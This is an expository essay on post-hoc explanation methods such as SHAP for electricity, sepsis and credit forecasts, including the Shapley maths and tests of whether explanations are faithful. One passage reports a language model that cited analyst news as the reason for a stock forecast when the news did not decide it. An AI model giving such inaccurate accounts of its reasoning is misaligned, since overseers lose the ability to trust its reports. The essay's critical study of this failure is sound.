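# Post-hoc explanations as a safeguard in high-stakes forecasting: what they show and what they do not certify

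## Forecasting models, their explanations and the people who oversee them

A post-hoc explanation is an account of a trained model's output that a separate method produces after training. Developers attach these explanations to models that forecast electricity demand, illness in hospital patients and losses on loans. The explanation is usually a list of the inputs that pushed a forecast up or down. Buyers and supervisors of these models tend to treat the list as a safeguard alongside validation, or even in place of it. Validation means testing a model against real outcomes for a stated task, population and period.

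Rostami-Tabar, Greene and colleagues (2025), in *Good intentions, unintended consequences*, describe forecasting as using data collected in sequence over time to predict future values. Kreuzer, Zdravkovic and Papapetrou (2025), in *PAX-TS*, formally define a forecasting model as one that takes *d* series of measurements over the last *b* time steps and outputs values for the next *h* steps. For example, a model that uses hourly load, temperature and humidity from the past week to forecast each hour of tomorrow has *d* = 3, *b* = 168 and *h* = 24. A hospital's risk score or a bank's estimate of default fits this pattern only loosely, since it is a single probability for one person, but it also predicts an outcome that nobody yet knows.

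### Three forecasts and who acts on them

PJM Interconnection runs the power grid for more than 67 million people in 13 American states and the District of Columbia. Every day it forecasts the next day's hourly demand for electricity, called load. The inputs are a weighted average of three vendors' weather forecasts, past load and weather, and a flag for weekdays and holidays (PJM, 2023). Neural networks and programs that search for similar past days turn these inputs into a forecast. Control-room staff, called dispatchers, then alter the forecast throughout their shift. A dispatcher is thus an overseer, a person who may accept, correct or reject a forecast before anyone acts on it.

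The time for doing so is short but workable. PJM must publish the day-ahead forecast by 1 p.m., and the run that commits power plants for reliability takes place at 6 p.m. (PJM, 2024). Meters have recorded the actual load by the end of the next day.

Forecast error is the gap between the forecast and the outcome. For load, *Reliable Grid Forecasting* (2026) gives the mean absolute percentage error as the standard measure. For each of *n* hours one takes the gap between actual load *y* and forecast *ŷ*, ignores its sign, and divides by the actual load; the average is the score:

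MAPE = (100/*n*) × Σ |*y* − *ŷ*| / *y*

PJM's *Load Forecasting* sets a target of forecasts within 3% of actual use. Smoker and Kimmel (2026), in *System Operations Report*, told PJM's operating committee that the hourly error averaged 1.60% in July 2026. But the forecast for the peak hour was off by more than 3% on seven days that month, and they attributed all seven misses to the weather, with smoke in the air on two of those days. The average error in January 2026 was similar, at 1.73%, but Smith and Kimmel (2026), in *System Operations Report*, show that the forecast for the peak was 7.65% too high on the worst day.

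Percentage error treats forecasts that are too high and too low alike, but their consequences for the grid differ. A forecast that is too high keeps unneeded plants on standby, while one that is too low can leave the operator short of reserves in an emergency. During the December 2022 storm, one American grid operator's day-ahead forecast was as much as 11.6% too low, according to Power Magazine's report on a federal inquiry. Caution can also be expensive. *Winter Storm Fern* (Romero Luna, 2026), an analysis by PJM's market monitor, reports that generators were paid $805 million for costs that market prices did not cover during ten days of cold in January and February 2026, when PJM's load forecasts ran high. PJM also committed generation early because gas supplies were uncertain and some plants could not start in severe cold, and the analysis does not give the share of the sum caused by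 the load forecasts.

Hospital staff have less time to act on a forecast. Sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection in which organs begin to fail, and the software company Epic supplies hundreds of American hospitals with a model that scores inpatients for their risk of it. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* describes the current version as an ensemble of decision trees trained on each hospital's own data. Its inputs include age, diagnoses, laboratory values, vital signs, nursing assessments and medication. Such scores update as new data arrive, and a high score alerts a nurse or doctor. The Society of Critical Care Medicine's *Surviving Sepsis Campaign Adult Guidelines* recommend giving antimicrobial drugs ideally within one hour of recognising probable sepsis, and suggest allowing up to three hours if sepsis is only possible and the patient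 is not in shock.

Each hour of delay in treatment is associated with a 4% rise in mortality, so missing a case can be fatal. A false alarm takes up attention and may lead to unnecessary antibiotics. Kathryn Pendleton, who directs a medical intensive care unit, told CHEST Physician that the new guidance has "backed off a bit" from giving everyone antibiotics in the first hour.

Whether the patient had sepsis becomes clear over the following hours or days, and the answer depends partly on the definition used, since clinicians and researchers use more than one. A score of 20% is right if about 20 in every 100 patients with that score go on to develop sepsis, so it cannot be judged from one patient. Any of these models is correct if its forecasts match outcomes over many cases, as accurately as the task requires.

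A bank's default model uses income, debts and payment history to estimate the probability that a borrower will stop repaying, commonly within a year. A loan officer or an automatic cut-off acts on that estimate within seconds to days. If the estimate is too low, the bank loses money on the loan, and if it is too high, a person who would have repaid is refused one. The bank waits a year or more to learn the outcome of a loan it grants. It never learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid, so it does not see its mistaken refusals.

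The same bank's trading-loss model uses the bank's positions and recent price movements to estimate a loss that the bank should exceed on, say, one trading day in a hundred. Risk managers use the estimate within the day to cut positions or set aside capital. An estimate that is too low leaves the bank exposed, while one that is too high ties up money. The bank knows each day's result by the next morning, but with a sound model, losses should exceed the estimate only two or three times a year, so it may take years of daily results to tell a sound model from a poor one.

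All three kinds of model learn from past data, and their forecasts can become unreliable when the data they receive differ from the data they learned from, a change called distribution shift. The COVID-19 pandemic cut electricity demand in ways no earlier year had shown. Data centres are now raising demand, and PJM's forecast of average yearly growth in the summer peak went from roughly 0.3% in 2021 to 3.6% in 2026. The same problem arises in a hospital when its patients or laboratory methods change, and in a bank when a recession follows a long boom.

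### Black boxes and ways of explaining them

An interpretable model is one whose workings a competent person can follow directly. *A Four-Dimensional Analysis of Explainable AI in Energy Forecasting* (Arabzadeh and Frank, 2025) gives linear regression, which adds up weighted inputs, and the single decision tree as examples. A black-box model can't be followed this way, either because it combines thousands of trees or millions of weights or because its owner keeps its workings secret. Post-hoc explanation methods are meant for black-box models, and they dominated, at 62%, in the 50 energy forecasting studies the paper reviewed.

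A model can be easy to read and still predict poorly. The first version of Epic's sepsis model was a regression with fixed coefficients, simple enough to write out on a page. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that outside tests scored its ability to tell high-risk from low-risk patients between 0.47 and 0.83, where 1 is perfect ranking and 0.5 is chance. The tree ensemble that replaced it is much harder to read. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* found scores of 0.82 to 0.92 over 227,091 hospital stays in four health systems, though the model produced a great many alerts and most were false. The studies cover different hospitals, so the comparison is rough.

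Two of the four main forms of black-box explanation are feature attributions and counterfactuals. A feature attribution assigns each input a share of the output. For a forecast of tomorrow's peak electricity demand, it might attribute some of the megawatts to the cold and some to the day being a Tuesday. The most common method, SHAP, uses a rule from game theory to divide the output among the inputs. A counterfactual explanation describes a change in the inputs that would have changed the result, such as a blood pressure reading that would have kept a patient's score below the alert threshold.

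A surrogate model is a simpler model that people fit to imitate the black box and then study in its place. Its forecasts may differ from the black box's. *Faithful and Interpretable Explanations for Complex Ensemble Time Series Forecasts* (2025) offers an optional scaling step for cases where the two diverge, but acknowledges that the step "lacks any theoretical support".

A language model now usually writes the narrative that turns such numbers into sentences. The instructions in *From XAI to Stories* (2026) ask for at most six plain-language bullet points telling a lay reader why the forecasting model produced an energy forecast and how much confidence the forecast deserves. An attribution can help explain why the model produced the forecast, but it doesn't record how often similar forecasts came true, so a narrator with only the attribution must base the stated confidence on something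 else.

Any of these forms can be local, explaining one forecast, or global, explaining the model's overall behaviour. A dispatcher or nurse on shift needs a local explanation, while a committee that approves a model will mostly look at global ones.

### What people hope for, and five questions

Explanations are offered in the hope that an overseer who sees what information a model used can tell when to distrust the model. *TimeSAE* (2026), which presents a method for explaining time-series models, mentions "enabling human-in-the-loop verification" in healthcare and energy. *Using LLMs for Explainable, Data-Driven Insight Generation from Time Series* (2026) calls explainability a critical requirement for forecasts in finance and economics, and Arabzadeh and Frank call it a necessary condition for human oversight of energy forecasts.

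There is good reason to hope that explanations can help people notice what a forecast leaves out, as school closures on the PJM grid illustrate. Districts announce closures for snow between 10 p.m. and 5 a.m., according to PJM's *January Cold Weather Operations* (2026). That is long after the 1 p.m. deadline for the forecast and just before the morning peak between 7 and 9. If an explanation shows that the forecast is based only on temperature and the calendar, a dispatcher who has heard about the closures can see that it doesn't account for them. But the explanation cannot show how large the correction should be, and PJM itself finds the effect of closures hard to translate into megawatts.

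*CoLaX* (2026), which presents another explanation method for time series, warns that the main risk is over-reliance, or "treating explanations as evidence a prediction is correct". Separating five questions that the word "explainable" combines helps show why this is a mistake.

1. Reliance: does the model's output depend on inputs that bear on the outcome? A load model may depend on temperature, as it should, while its explanation puts most of the weight on the day of the week.
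2. Faithfulness: does the explanation match what the model actually computes? It may match perfectly on a forecast that turns out badly wrong.
3. Correctness: do the forecasts agree with the outcomes that follow? A default model may be accurate over all borrowers and still turn away creditworthy people from one group far more often than from another.
4. Fairness: does the model treat the people and groups it affects equitably? It may do so, and its explanations may still look just the same on good forecasts as on bad ones.
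5. Usefulness: can an overseer use the explanation to catch a bad forecast in time to act?

The January 2026 storm shows how an explanation can be faithful to a forecast that turns out to be wrong. On 22 January, PJM expected a peak of about 147 gigawatts on the morning of the 27th. Its staff later called that figure logical: the winter record was 144, demand growth since then had added about 2, and the colder weather expected added roughly another 2. This account has the form of an attribution, a starting value plus contributions, although no explanation method produced it. An expert checking it that day would have found little to object to. But the wind-adjusted temperature on the 27th was 6°F warmer than forecast, and the highest load of the cold spell, two days later, was 140 gigawatts.

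Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, distinguish faithfulness, which is tested by comparing the explanation with the model, from what they call reliability, which is tested by comparing the model's predictions with what happened. Only the second test uses real outcomes, so no amount of care over the explanation can replace it. Iyer (2026), in *Auditing World-Model Explanations in Retail Forecasting*, provides some direct evidence. Iyer checked the explanations of sales forecasts for several properties, including stability and whether a deeper price cut raises the forecast. Across 703 configurations, the number of checks passed had no relation to accuracy (a rank correlation of 0.02). Those explanations were built into the models rather than added afterwards, which if anything should have favoured them.

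An explanation's usefulness depends as much on the reader as on the explanation itself. One of the 21 forecasting experts whom Rostami-Tabar and colleagues interviewed complained that people look only at the single forecast figure and discard the range of uncertainty around it. A reader with that habit may take a fluent explanation as one more reason to accept the figure. *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026), which describes machine-written narratives in its subtitle as "Trust Heuristics Rather Than Decision Aids", tests whether language models prompted to act as readers with little statistical training can tell a reliable forecast from an unreliable one. Because no people took the reader's role, the test is at best indirect evidence about nurses, dispatchers and loan officers.

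## What a feature attribution says about a forecast

Suppose a model's average forecast of a region's peak demand is 30,000 MW, and its forecast for tomorrow is 36,000 MW. A feature attribution divides the 6,000 MW difference among the model's inputs to quantify how much the model relied on each. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, an attribution method based on a rule that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for sharing the proceeds of a cooperative game among its players. In SHAP, the inputs are the players and the model's output is the proceeds.

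### The Shapley value

Let *n* be the number of inputs, and let *v*(*S*) be the forecast when the model has only the inputs in some group *S*. The share of input *i* is

φ(*i*) = Σ [ |*S*|! × (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* and *i*) − *v*(*S*) ]

The sum runs over every group *S* that leaves out *i*, including the empty group. The second bracket is the change in the forecast when *i* joins the group. The first bracket is a weight, where |*S*| is the number of inputs in the group and ! means factorial (3! = 3 × 2 × 1 = 6, and 0! = 1). The weight is the fraction of all possible orderings of the inputs in which exactly the members of *S* come before *i*. The Shapley value is therefore the average change in the forecast when *i* joins the inputs before it, taken over all orderings.

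Suppose the model forecasts tomorrow's peak from two inputs, yesterday's load and the temperature. With neither, it forecasts the average of 30,000 MW. With yesterday's load alone it forecasts 33,000 MW, with the temperature alone 32,000 MW, and with both 36,000 MW. The two inputs can be added in two orders, so each order has a weight of one half.

| Order of joining | Change from yesterday's load | Change from temperature |
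|---|---|---|
| Load, then temperature | 3,000 MW | 3,000 MW |
| Temperature, then load | 4,000 MW | 2,000 MW |
| Average (Shapley value) | 3,500 MW | 2,500 MW |

The two shares add up to 6,000 MW, which is the forecast minus the baseline. Shares always add up to this difference, for any model and any number of inputs, a property called efficiency. On their own, the inputs add 3,000 and 2,000 MW. The remaining 1,000 MW arises only when the model has both, and the rule splits it evenly, so the shares are 3,500 and 2,500 MW. A dispatcher who sees only these shares cannot tell that 500 MW of each depends on the model having both inputs.

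Shapley's rule is the only one that meets four conditions: the shares add up to the total, interchangeable inputs get equal shares, an input that never changes *v* gets nothing, and the shares in a sum of two games are the sums of the shares in each. This is a strong argument for the rule once *v* is chosen, but the conditions don't determine *v*. Most models cannot run with an input missing, so somebody has to decide what a forecast "without the temperature" means. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, conclude from a survey of 105 works that no attribution method is free of such assumptions, and propose a ten-item checklist for reporting them.

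### Baselines, missing inputs and correlated inputs

An attribution divides the difference between a forecast and a baseline among the inputs, so changing the baseline changes the shares even though the forecast stays the same. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) gives an input's share in a linear model as its coefficient multiplied by its distance from its average. For example, suppose a linear model adds 200 MW to its forecast for each degree the temperature drops. On a day when the temperature is 0°C, the temperature's share is +2,400 MW against a yearly average of 12°C, but −400 MW against a January average of −2°C. Both figures are correct, because the first compares the day with a typical day of the year and the second compares it with a typical day in January.

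Choosing a baseline is harder for calendar inputs. Hertel, Pütz and colleagues point out in *Explainable time-series forecasting with sampling-free SHAP for Transformers* that if the baseline is a working day, the holiday input gets an attribution of zero on every working day. They see no meaningful baseline for the day of the week, since every sequence of weekdays is equally common.

Many methods avoid a fixed baseline by repeatedly drawing the missing inputs from past data and averaging the resulting forecasts. Marginal values (also called interventional) come from drawing the missing inputs independently of the ones the model has, while conditional values (also called observational) come from drawing only what is likely given the ones it has. The two are the same if the inputs are independent of each other, but inputs in forecasting rarely are. For example, cold hours are mostly winter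 hours, and a high load on Tuesday usually follows a high load on Monday.

Drawing feature values independently can produce impossible combinations. Hertel, Pütz and colleagues give the examples of an outside temperature of 30°C in winter and a Monday midnight followed by a Friday noon. *shapr* (2025), which describes software for computing conditional Shapley values, warns that a model's output for such inputs has little practical relevance because its training data contained nothing like them.

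Conditional draws avoid this problem, but they can give a share to an input that the model never uses. Suppose a model uses the temperature from station A only, and a nearby station B always records the same temperature as A. The baseline is 30,000 MW and the forecast is 32,000 MW. With independent draws, station A gets the full 2,000 MW and station B gets nothing. With conditional draws, B's reading determines A's, so B alone moves the forecast to 32,000 MW, and the rule gives each station 1,000 MW. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) contains a similar case with two binary inputs. Chen and colleagues found the same effect in real data on 25,535 people, using a linear model trained to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist measurement. Body mass index was not an input, yet it received a share under conditional draws, which reduced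 the shares of the other inputs.

Conditional values are also harder to compute. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) explains that the distribution of the missing inputs given the others is usually unknown, so software has to estimate it. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) shows that the resulting values are very sensitive to sparse data.

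Chen and colleagues argue that neither choice is right in general, and give an example for each. In the first, they trained a default model on loans from the lending site LendingClub, ranked each applicant's inputs by their shares, and set up to ten of them to the average in that order. The predicted risk of default fell much faster with the marginal ranking. This was nearly guaranteed, since a marginal share in a linear model measures the effect of setting an input to its average, but it shows which question marginal values answer. In the second example, 40 of 1,000 genes determined a simulated response to a drug, and the conditional ranking found more of the 40. That suits a biologist, who cares more about the genes than about the model. Marginal values are a better fit for someone asking what the model relies on, despite the unrealistic days. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature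 attributions* (2022) likewise recommends them for debugging, because they can show whether a model uses a person's weight or their body mass index when the two are closely related.

In forecasting, the inputs most closely related to each other are often past values of the same series, called lags. Suppose a linear model's forecast is 4,000 MW above average, and the marginal shares are 1,000 MW for yesterday's load and 3,000 MW for the load a week ago. If the two loads have a correlation of 0.9, are equally far above average and follow a normal distribution, the conditional shares are 1,900 and 2,100 MW. A reader given the marginal shares would think the model depends mainly on the load a week ago, while a reader given the conditional shares would think it depends on both loads about equally, even though both explanations describe the same forecast.

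### Which past hour, and for which hour ahead

A complete attribution for a load forecast shows how much each past hour's load mattered to each hour of the forecast, not just that past load mattered. Last night's load might dominate the forecast for the next hour but have little effect on the forecast for tomorrow evening. The attribution is therefore a grid, with past hours along one side and future hours along the other.

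Filling in the grid for every hour takes a lot of computation. Hertel, Pütz and colleagues count 2,184 input values in a model that uses a week of hourly history to forecast the next week. PermutationSHAP, a standard method that samples orderings of the inputs at random, would need about 4.4 million runs of the model to explain a single forecast. Researchers therefore often group neighbouring hours and treat each group as a single input.

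Cardenas, Arjona and Delicado (2026), in *Autorelevance function and other feature relevance measures for univariate time series*, tested whether such measures find the right lags in a series they had generated. Each value was 0.4 times the previous one, minus 0.5 times the one three steps back, plus noise, so the value two steps back had no direct effect. They fitted a standard statistical model and a neural network. To keep the series plausible, they replaced a missing lag with the model's one-step forecast of it. Lags 1 and 3 were clearly the most important in both models, and the relevance of lag 2 was close to zero in the statistical model.

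*Explainable Deep Learning for Price-Trade Dynamics* (2026) applies the same approach to finance. It splits a forecast of the next price return into a baseline, a share for each past return and a share for each past trading volume. This separates the latest trade's effect on the forecast from the combined effect of older trades.

Some grids of past and future hours come from methods other than Shapley values. Kreuzer and colleagues raise or lower one past value by a few per cent, smooth the change into its neighbours, and record how each step of the forecast responds. The resulting numbers measure sensitivity to small changes and do not add up to the forecast. *NVExplain* (Li, Ravikiran and Gautam, 2026) builds a grid of 128 past steps by 72 future ones from the changes in a model's internal state as its window moves forward. Those changes are the same for every future hour. The grid differs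 between future hours only because of a decay formula that its designers chose, so the differences are weak evidence that the model itself relies on different lags for different hours.

### Leaving inputs out of a load forecast

Some newer models can run with inputs missing, which removes the need to fill them in. Developers train a time-series foundation model on a large and varied collection of series so that it can forecast a new series without further training. It accepts histories of different lengths and optional extra inputs. Hertel, Schäfer and colleagues (2026) used this flexibility in *Explainable Load Forecasting with Covariate-Informed Time Series Foundation Models* to explain day-ahead load forecasts for the German state of Baden-Württemberg. They divided the past load into four periods and added holidays, temperature and sunshine as further inputs. These seven inputs make 2⁷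 = 128 possible groups. The researchers ran each model on every group and applied the Shapley formula exactly, with the average load over roughly the previous year as the baseline. An explanation took about 5 seconds for Chronos-2 and about 6 minutes for TabPFN-TS.

Their accuracy tests compared a year of forecasts with the actual load. The mean absolute percentage error was 2.44% for Chronos-2 and 2.55% for TabPFN-TS, compared with 2.34% for a model they had trained on almost nine years of local data and 5.24% for a simple rule that repeats the last day of the same type. All the models that used weather received the actual weather instead of a weather forecast, so errors in operation would be higher.

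There was no such yardstick for the explanations, so Hertel, Schäfer and colleagues compared them with what experts know about electricity demand. The shares looked sensible. Holidays lowered the forecast, and falling temperatures raised it on cold days. On 7 January, the first working day after the Christmas period, the holiday input pushed the Chronos-2 forecast up and the previous day's low load pulled it down. The meter readings, not the explanation, revealed that the forecast was too low, though the explanation suggests a reason.

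An input's share of the attribution can understate how much it improves the forecast. In Chronos-2, past load accounted for 89% of the total attribution, and holidays, temperature and sunshine for only 11%. Yet adding those three inputs cut the model's average error by 27%, from 214 to 156 MW. Past load explains most of the ordinary daily and weekly swing around the average, which is large and easy to predict. The other inputs help mostly on unusual days, when they prevent large errors.

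The reverse also happens, so a large share of the attribution doesn't on its own show whether an input is helping the forecast. *On the Encoding of Calendar Features in Covariate-Informed Time Series Foundation Models* (Kreusel, Beichter and colleagues, 2026) applies the same method to four foundation models and nine datasets from energy, transport, traffic and water. In the two versions of the calendar inputs it analyses, these inputs had 20–34% of the attribution on holidays and at most 14% on other days. On ordinary days TimesFM-3 gave them more weight than Chronos-2 did, and its forecasts were slightly worse than without calendar inputs. With one of the two versions, its scaled error rose from 0.602 to 0.633. On holidays the same inputs roughly halved its error.

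### A model trained to work with missing inputs

SHAPformer, by Hertel, Pütz and colleagues, is trained to handle missing inputs, which foundation models happen to tolerate. Training randomly hides each day of past load, and each of the other inputs, half of the time. To explain a forecast, the software runs the model on every possible group of inputs and blocks its access to the rest. The December 2025 preprint reported results for artificial data and German load data, and the 2026 version in *Nature Communications* added electricity prices.

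Training with gaps reduced accuracy only slightly on the load data. SHAPformer's root mean squared error, a measure of typical error that penalises large misses more heavily, was 265.9 MW, against 263.1 MW for an ordinary Transformer, the type of neural network it is based on. On prices SHAPformer was more accurate, with an error of €33.00 per megawatt-hour against €35.79. It explained a load forecast in 0.6 seconds, while PermutationSHAP took 484 seconds to explain the ordinary Transformer. These figures measure forecast accuracy and computing time, not whether the explanations are correct.

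To test the explanations, Hertel, Pütz and colleagues generated series from known rules and computed the Shapley values of the rules themselves. SHAPformer's importance percentages were off by 1.64 points on average, compared with 7.98 for PermutationSHAP and 5.41 for WindowSHAP, which groups hours. SHAPformer also assigned almost no importance to two inputs of pure noise, though it understated the effect of the month. This is better evidence than a comparison with expert opinion, but it is more about the data than about the model, because a model may learn something other than the rule that generated its data, and an accurate explanation of that model would then score badly. The comparison also varies both the explanation method and the model, since PermutationSHAP and WindowSHAP explained an ordinary Transformer instead of SHAPformer.

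On real load data, past load ranked first in SHAPformer's explanations, while both rival methods gave it a much smaller share in the ordinary Transformer and emphasized the hour and the day of the week. The two models' errors differ by about 1%. Hertel, Pütz and colleagues note that both patterns of reliance are reasonable. Because the comparison changes both the model and the explanation method, it doesn't show how much each contributes to the difference. Even SHAPformer's own percentages varied by between one and two points when the researchers retrained it from a different random start.

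### Attributing the error instead of the forecast

All the shares in megawatts so far divide up a forecast, and one can compute them before anybody knows what the load will be. TempShap, a method that Zhao, Chelnokova and colleagues (2026), in *TempShap*, published in October 2026, divides up the forecast's error. It keeps the Shapley formula and changes *v*. For each hour of the forecast,

*v*(*S*) = −(*y* − *ŷ*(*S*))²

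where *y* is the actual outcome and *ŷ*(*S*) is the forecast from the inputs in *S*. An input gets a positive share if it made the forecast more accurate and a negative one if it made it less accurate.

In the example with two inputs, suppose the actual peak is 36,000 MW. The average forecast of 30,000 MW is 6,000 MW too low, a squared error of 36 million. The squared error is 9 million with yesterday's load alone, 16 million with the temperature alone, and zero with both. The formula attributes 21.5 million of the 36 million reduction to yesterday's load and 14.5 million to the temperature. If the actual peak had been 33,000 MW, the temperature's contribution to reducing the error would have been slightly negative, but its contribution to the forecast would still have been 2,500 MW.

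A developer can use this kind of attribution to see which inputs are worth keeping. It cannot help a dispatcher the evening before, because the outcome *y* is not yet known, which is why Zhao and colleagues call their method retrospective. Cardenas and colleagues compute their lag measures in two ways, from changes in the forecast and from changes in its error, and only the second needs outcomes.

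Zhao and colleagues ran TempShap on three types of model and three datasets (weather, the oil temperature of electrical transformers, and exchange rates). Their experiments concern the attributions, and they report the models' accuracy only as background. In one experiment, they made artificial data in which one input mattered only around step 9.5 of a 24-step window and another only around step 17.5. TempShap placed their importance at steps 9.7 and 17.0. Another experiment used two nearly identical inputs. Removing one at a time captured only 50% of their joint contribution, since the remaining input supplied almost the same information, while TempShap gave the pair 104%. But when Zhao and colleagues treated the whole history of each input as one player, instead of each hour separately, the pair received 347%. The formula fixes the total over all inputs, and the share any pair receives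 depends on how the inputs are divided into players.

On the real data, switching *v* from the error to the forecast made little difference to the timing. The average position of the most influential hours moved by at most 0.3 steps, and the top-ranked input changed in only one of nine cases. How missing values were filled in mattered far more when the rankings were tested by deleting inputs in order of importance and measuring how quickly the error grew. When averages replaced the deleted values, TempShap's ranking beat that of Kreuzer and colleagues in 24 of 27 runs. When the replacements were estimated from the remaining inputs, it did so in only 3.

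## Whether the explanation matches the model

Faithfulness is how well an explanation matches what the model computes. People easily confuse it with plausibility, which is how sensible the explanation looks to someone who knows the field. An expert who reads an attribution can usually judge only its plausibility. Sarpong and Commey distinguish what the model does with an input from what a human would do with it.

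An explanation can match the model and still include an input that seems irrelevant. Suppose a model forecasts a region's electricity demand using a rooftop thermometer that picks up waste heat from a nearby fan, and a second sensor that measures only the fan's heat. The model subtracts the second reading from the first to recover the air temperature. The fan has no bearing on the region's demand, so a dispatcher would be puzzled to see its sensor in the explanation, but the model does rely on it. Statisticians call such an input a suppressor variable. *Explainable AI needs formalization* reports that SHAP and many other methods assign importance to suppressors, and treats this as a defect. That objection is fair if the reader wants to know what drives demand, but the explanation is still correct about what the model relies on.

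Gong, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *TimeLitmus*, recorded a plausible but false explanation from a language model, MiniMax-M3. They gave the model thirty days of prices for a share that had fallen by about 10%, together with news that an analyst had downgraded it. The model forecast a strong fall and cited the downgrade. When they replaced the downgrade with an upgrade and kept the prices the same, the model cited the upgrade as positive news but again forecast a strong fall, so the analyst's recommendation had not decided the forecast.

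### Deleting inputs

In the usual test of faithfulness, called deletion, the tester ranks the inputs by their shares, replaces them one by one with a neutral value, and records how far the forecast moves. If the ranking is faithful, the forecast should move faster than when the tester replaces inputs in random order. In an insertion test, the tester starts from neutral values and restores the real ones, and the original forecast should return quickly. Checking that the shares add up to the forecast minus the baseline cannot replace these tests because, as Sarpong and Commey point out, methods with this property pass trivially.

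Kechyn (2026), in *How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?*, ran both tests on a neural network trained on 174,685 series of grocery sales, using a version of SHAP to rank the inputs. In a random sample of 30 series, the ranking beat random order by an average of 0.22 on deletion and 0.27 on insertion, and neither result is likely to be due to chance. But the gaps varied widely across series, with standard deviations of 0.24 and 0.44. If they follow a normal distribution, the ranking did no better than random order for roughly a fifth of the series on deletion and a quarter on insertion. Because an overseer looks at one forecast at a time, the average offers only limited reassurance.

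Deletion assumes that the forecast's response to a missing input reflects how much the model relied on it. This is often doubtful in a time series, because deletion can create impossible inputs, just as independent draws do. For example, replacing last night's 6 p.m. load with the yearly average puts a dip in the evening peak that no real grid would produce. Li and colleagues note that careless replacements can break continuity and seasonality. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Economic Time Series* (2025) gives a financial example, in which added noise produces a yield curve (interest rates by length of loan) that is impossible given the earlier data. Deletion can also understate the model's reliance on an input, because when neighbouring hours carry nearly the same information, deleting one may hardly change the forecast.

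*Validating Explainer Methods* (Haag, Hopf and Staake, 2026) applied a deletion test to electricity demand. Its models estimated the yearly consumption per square metre of 1,262 Irish households from 14 characteristics, such as floor area and the number of adults. The study compared SHAP's and LIME's explanations of the same ensemble of decision trees. LIME fits a simple linear model to the black box's outputs on slightly altered copies of the input. For each household, the researchers took the characteristic to which each method gave the largest share and replaced it with its average, because a zero would have meant a house with no floor area or no occupants. When that characteristic had raised the estimate, the estimate moved about 6% further with SHAP's choice than with LIME's. When it had lowered the estimate, the estimate moved about 15% further. The researchers did not compare either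 method with a random choice of characteristic, so the test ranks the two without showing how good they are.

Haag and colleagues also scored consistency, which is whether an input's shares have a similar spread in five comparable groups of households. SHAP passed for all 14 inputs. Ordinary linear regression passed for only two, even though its coefficients give the shares exactly. A faithful explanation can therefore score badly on consistency, and a high score is not evidence of faithfulness.

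Results on one dataset may not carry over to another. Li and colleagues replaced the past values that an explanation ranked highest with the series average. The explanation passed at a future step if the forecast there moved clearly more than it did in control deletions. With the same forecasting model throughout, TimeSHAP, a Shapley-based method, passed at 99% of steps on electrical transformer data, 68% on exchange rates, 65% on weather and 44% on influenza-like illness. Their own method passed at 96% of steps on weather, even though the differences it shows between future steps come from a decay formula and not from the model. The test can therefore confirm that influential past values rank high, but not everything else that a grid of past and future hours appears to show, such as those differences.

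### Randomising the weights

Replacing a model's learned weights with random numbers erases everything it learned, so a faithful explanation should change too. Julius Adebayo and colleagues proposed this test for image models. According to *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), they had noticed that a map that only traces the edges in a picture can look coherent and have nothing to do with the model's decision. The equivalent in forecasting would be an explanation that highlights the latest few hours whatever the model does.

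*GeoXplain* (2026) applied the test to Aurora, a weather foundation model, randomising its parts step by step from the output back towards the input. The attributions collapsed completely once the randomisation reached the parts that take in the input. *GNN-VIEW* (2026) tested Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's slopes along a path from a baseline to the actual input. It compared attributions from a trained weather model with those from five randomised copies. The comparison gave similar results for 50 randomly chosen forecasts and for the 50 with the largest errors, so passing this test does not indicate whether a forecast is good.

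The result can depend on how the tester measures change. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), a study of an image model, one kind of map failed the test when compared with its randomised version by cosine similarity, scoring 0.963 where 1 means the same pattern. But the most important tenth of the image before randomisation had an overlap of only 0.109 with the most important tenth after it, close to the 0.10 expected by chance. Even a clear pass shows only that the explanation depends on the weights in some way, so *GeoXplain* treats the test as necessary but not sufficient.

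### Planting a known effect

A tester who plants an effect in the data knows in advance what the explanation should show. *Faithful and Interpretable Explanations for Complex Ensemble Time Series Forecasts* (October 2025) reports a test of this kind on 70 series of daily sales from Walmart departments. The forecasts came from AutoGluon, which combines very different forecasting models into one ensemble. No single explanation method suited all of these models, so the researchers trained a tree-based surrogate to imitate the ensemble's forecasts and applied SHAP to the surrogate. They then added an invented price to the data and adjusted demand to match. In their illustration, raising one item's price from $10 to $11 cuts that day's demand by 10 units. After they retrained the surrogate, the SHAP values for price had a correlation of 0.961 with the planted effects.

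This is strong evidence that SHAP recovered the direction and relative size of the effect. A correlation does not test the absolute size, and the scales differed. According to the paper, the test also covers one input's own effect and leaves interactions between inputs unresolved.

A bigger problem is that the paper describes retraining only the surrogate, not the ensemble. The two also use different inputs. The surrogate received calendar and trend information but deliberately few past values, because many lags would have diluted the shares. The ensemble may learn the weekly pattern from last week's sales while the surrogate learns it from the day of the week, in which case SHAP will attribute the pattern to the day of the week. The correlation of 0.961 therefore supports SHAP as an account of the surrogate much more than of the ensemble.

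The surrogate also imitated the ensemble less well on series that are hard to predict. By the paper's measure, 66 of the 70 department series were more predictable than pure noise, but only 496 of 3,049 individual products were. A shop that wants explanations for individual products would therefore mostly be using the surrogate where it matches the ensemble least well.

Researchers can also use planted effects to check the deletion test. In *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?*, Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025) hid a pattern, such as a pulse or a wave, in noisy series of 150 steps and trained networks to sort the series into two classes. They scored each explanation on whether it highlighted the planted pattern and on whether deleting the highlighted steps changed the network's output. In seven of eight datasets, explanations located the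 pattern better for the class where it was stronger or longer. In six of the eight, the deletion test scored them higher for the other class. Average correlations between the two scores ranged from −0.18 to 0.29.

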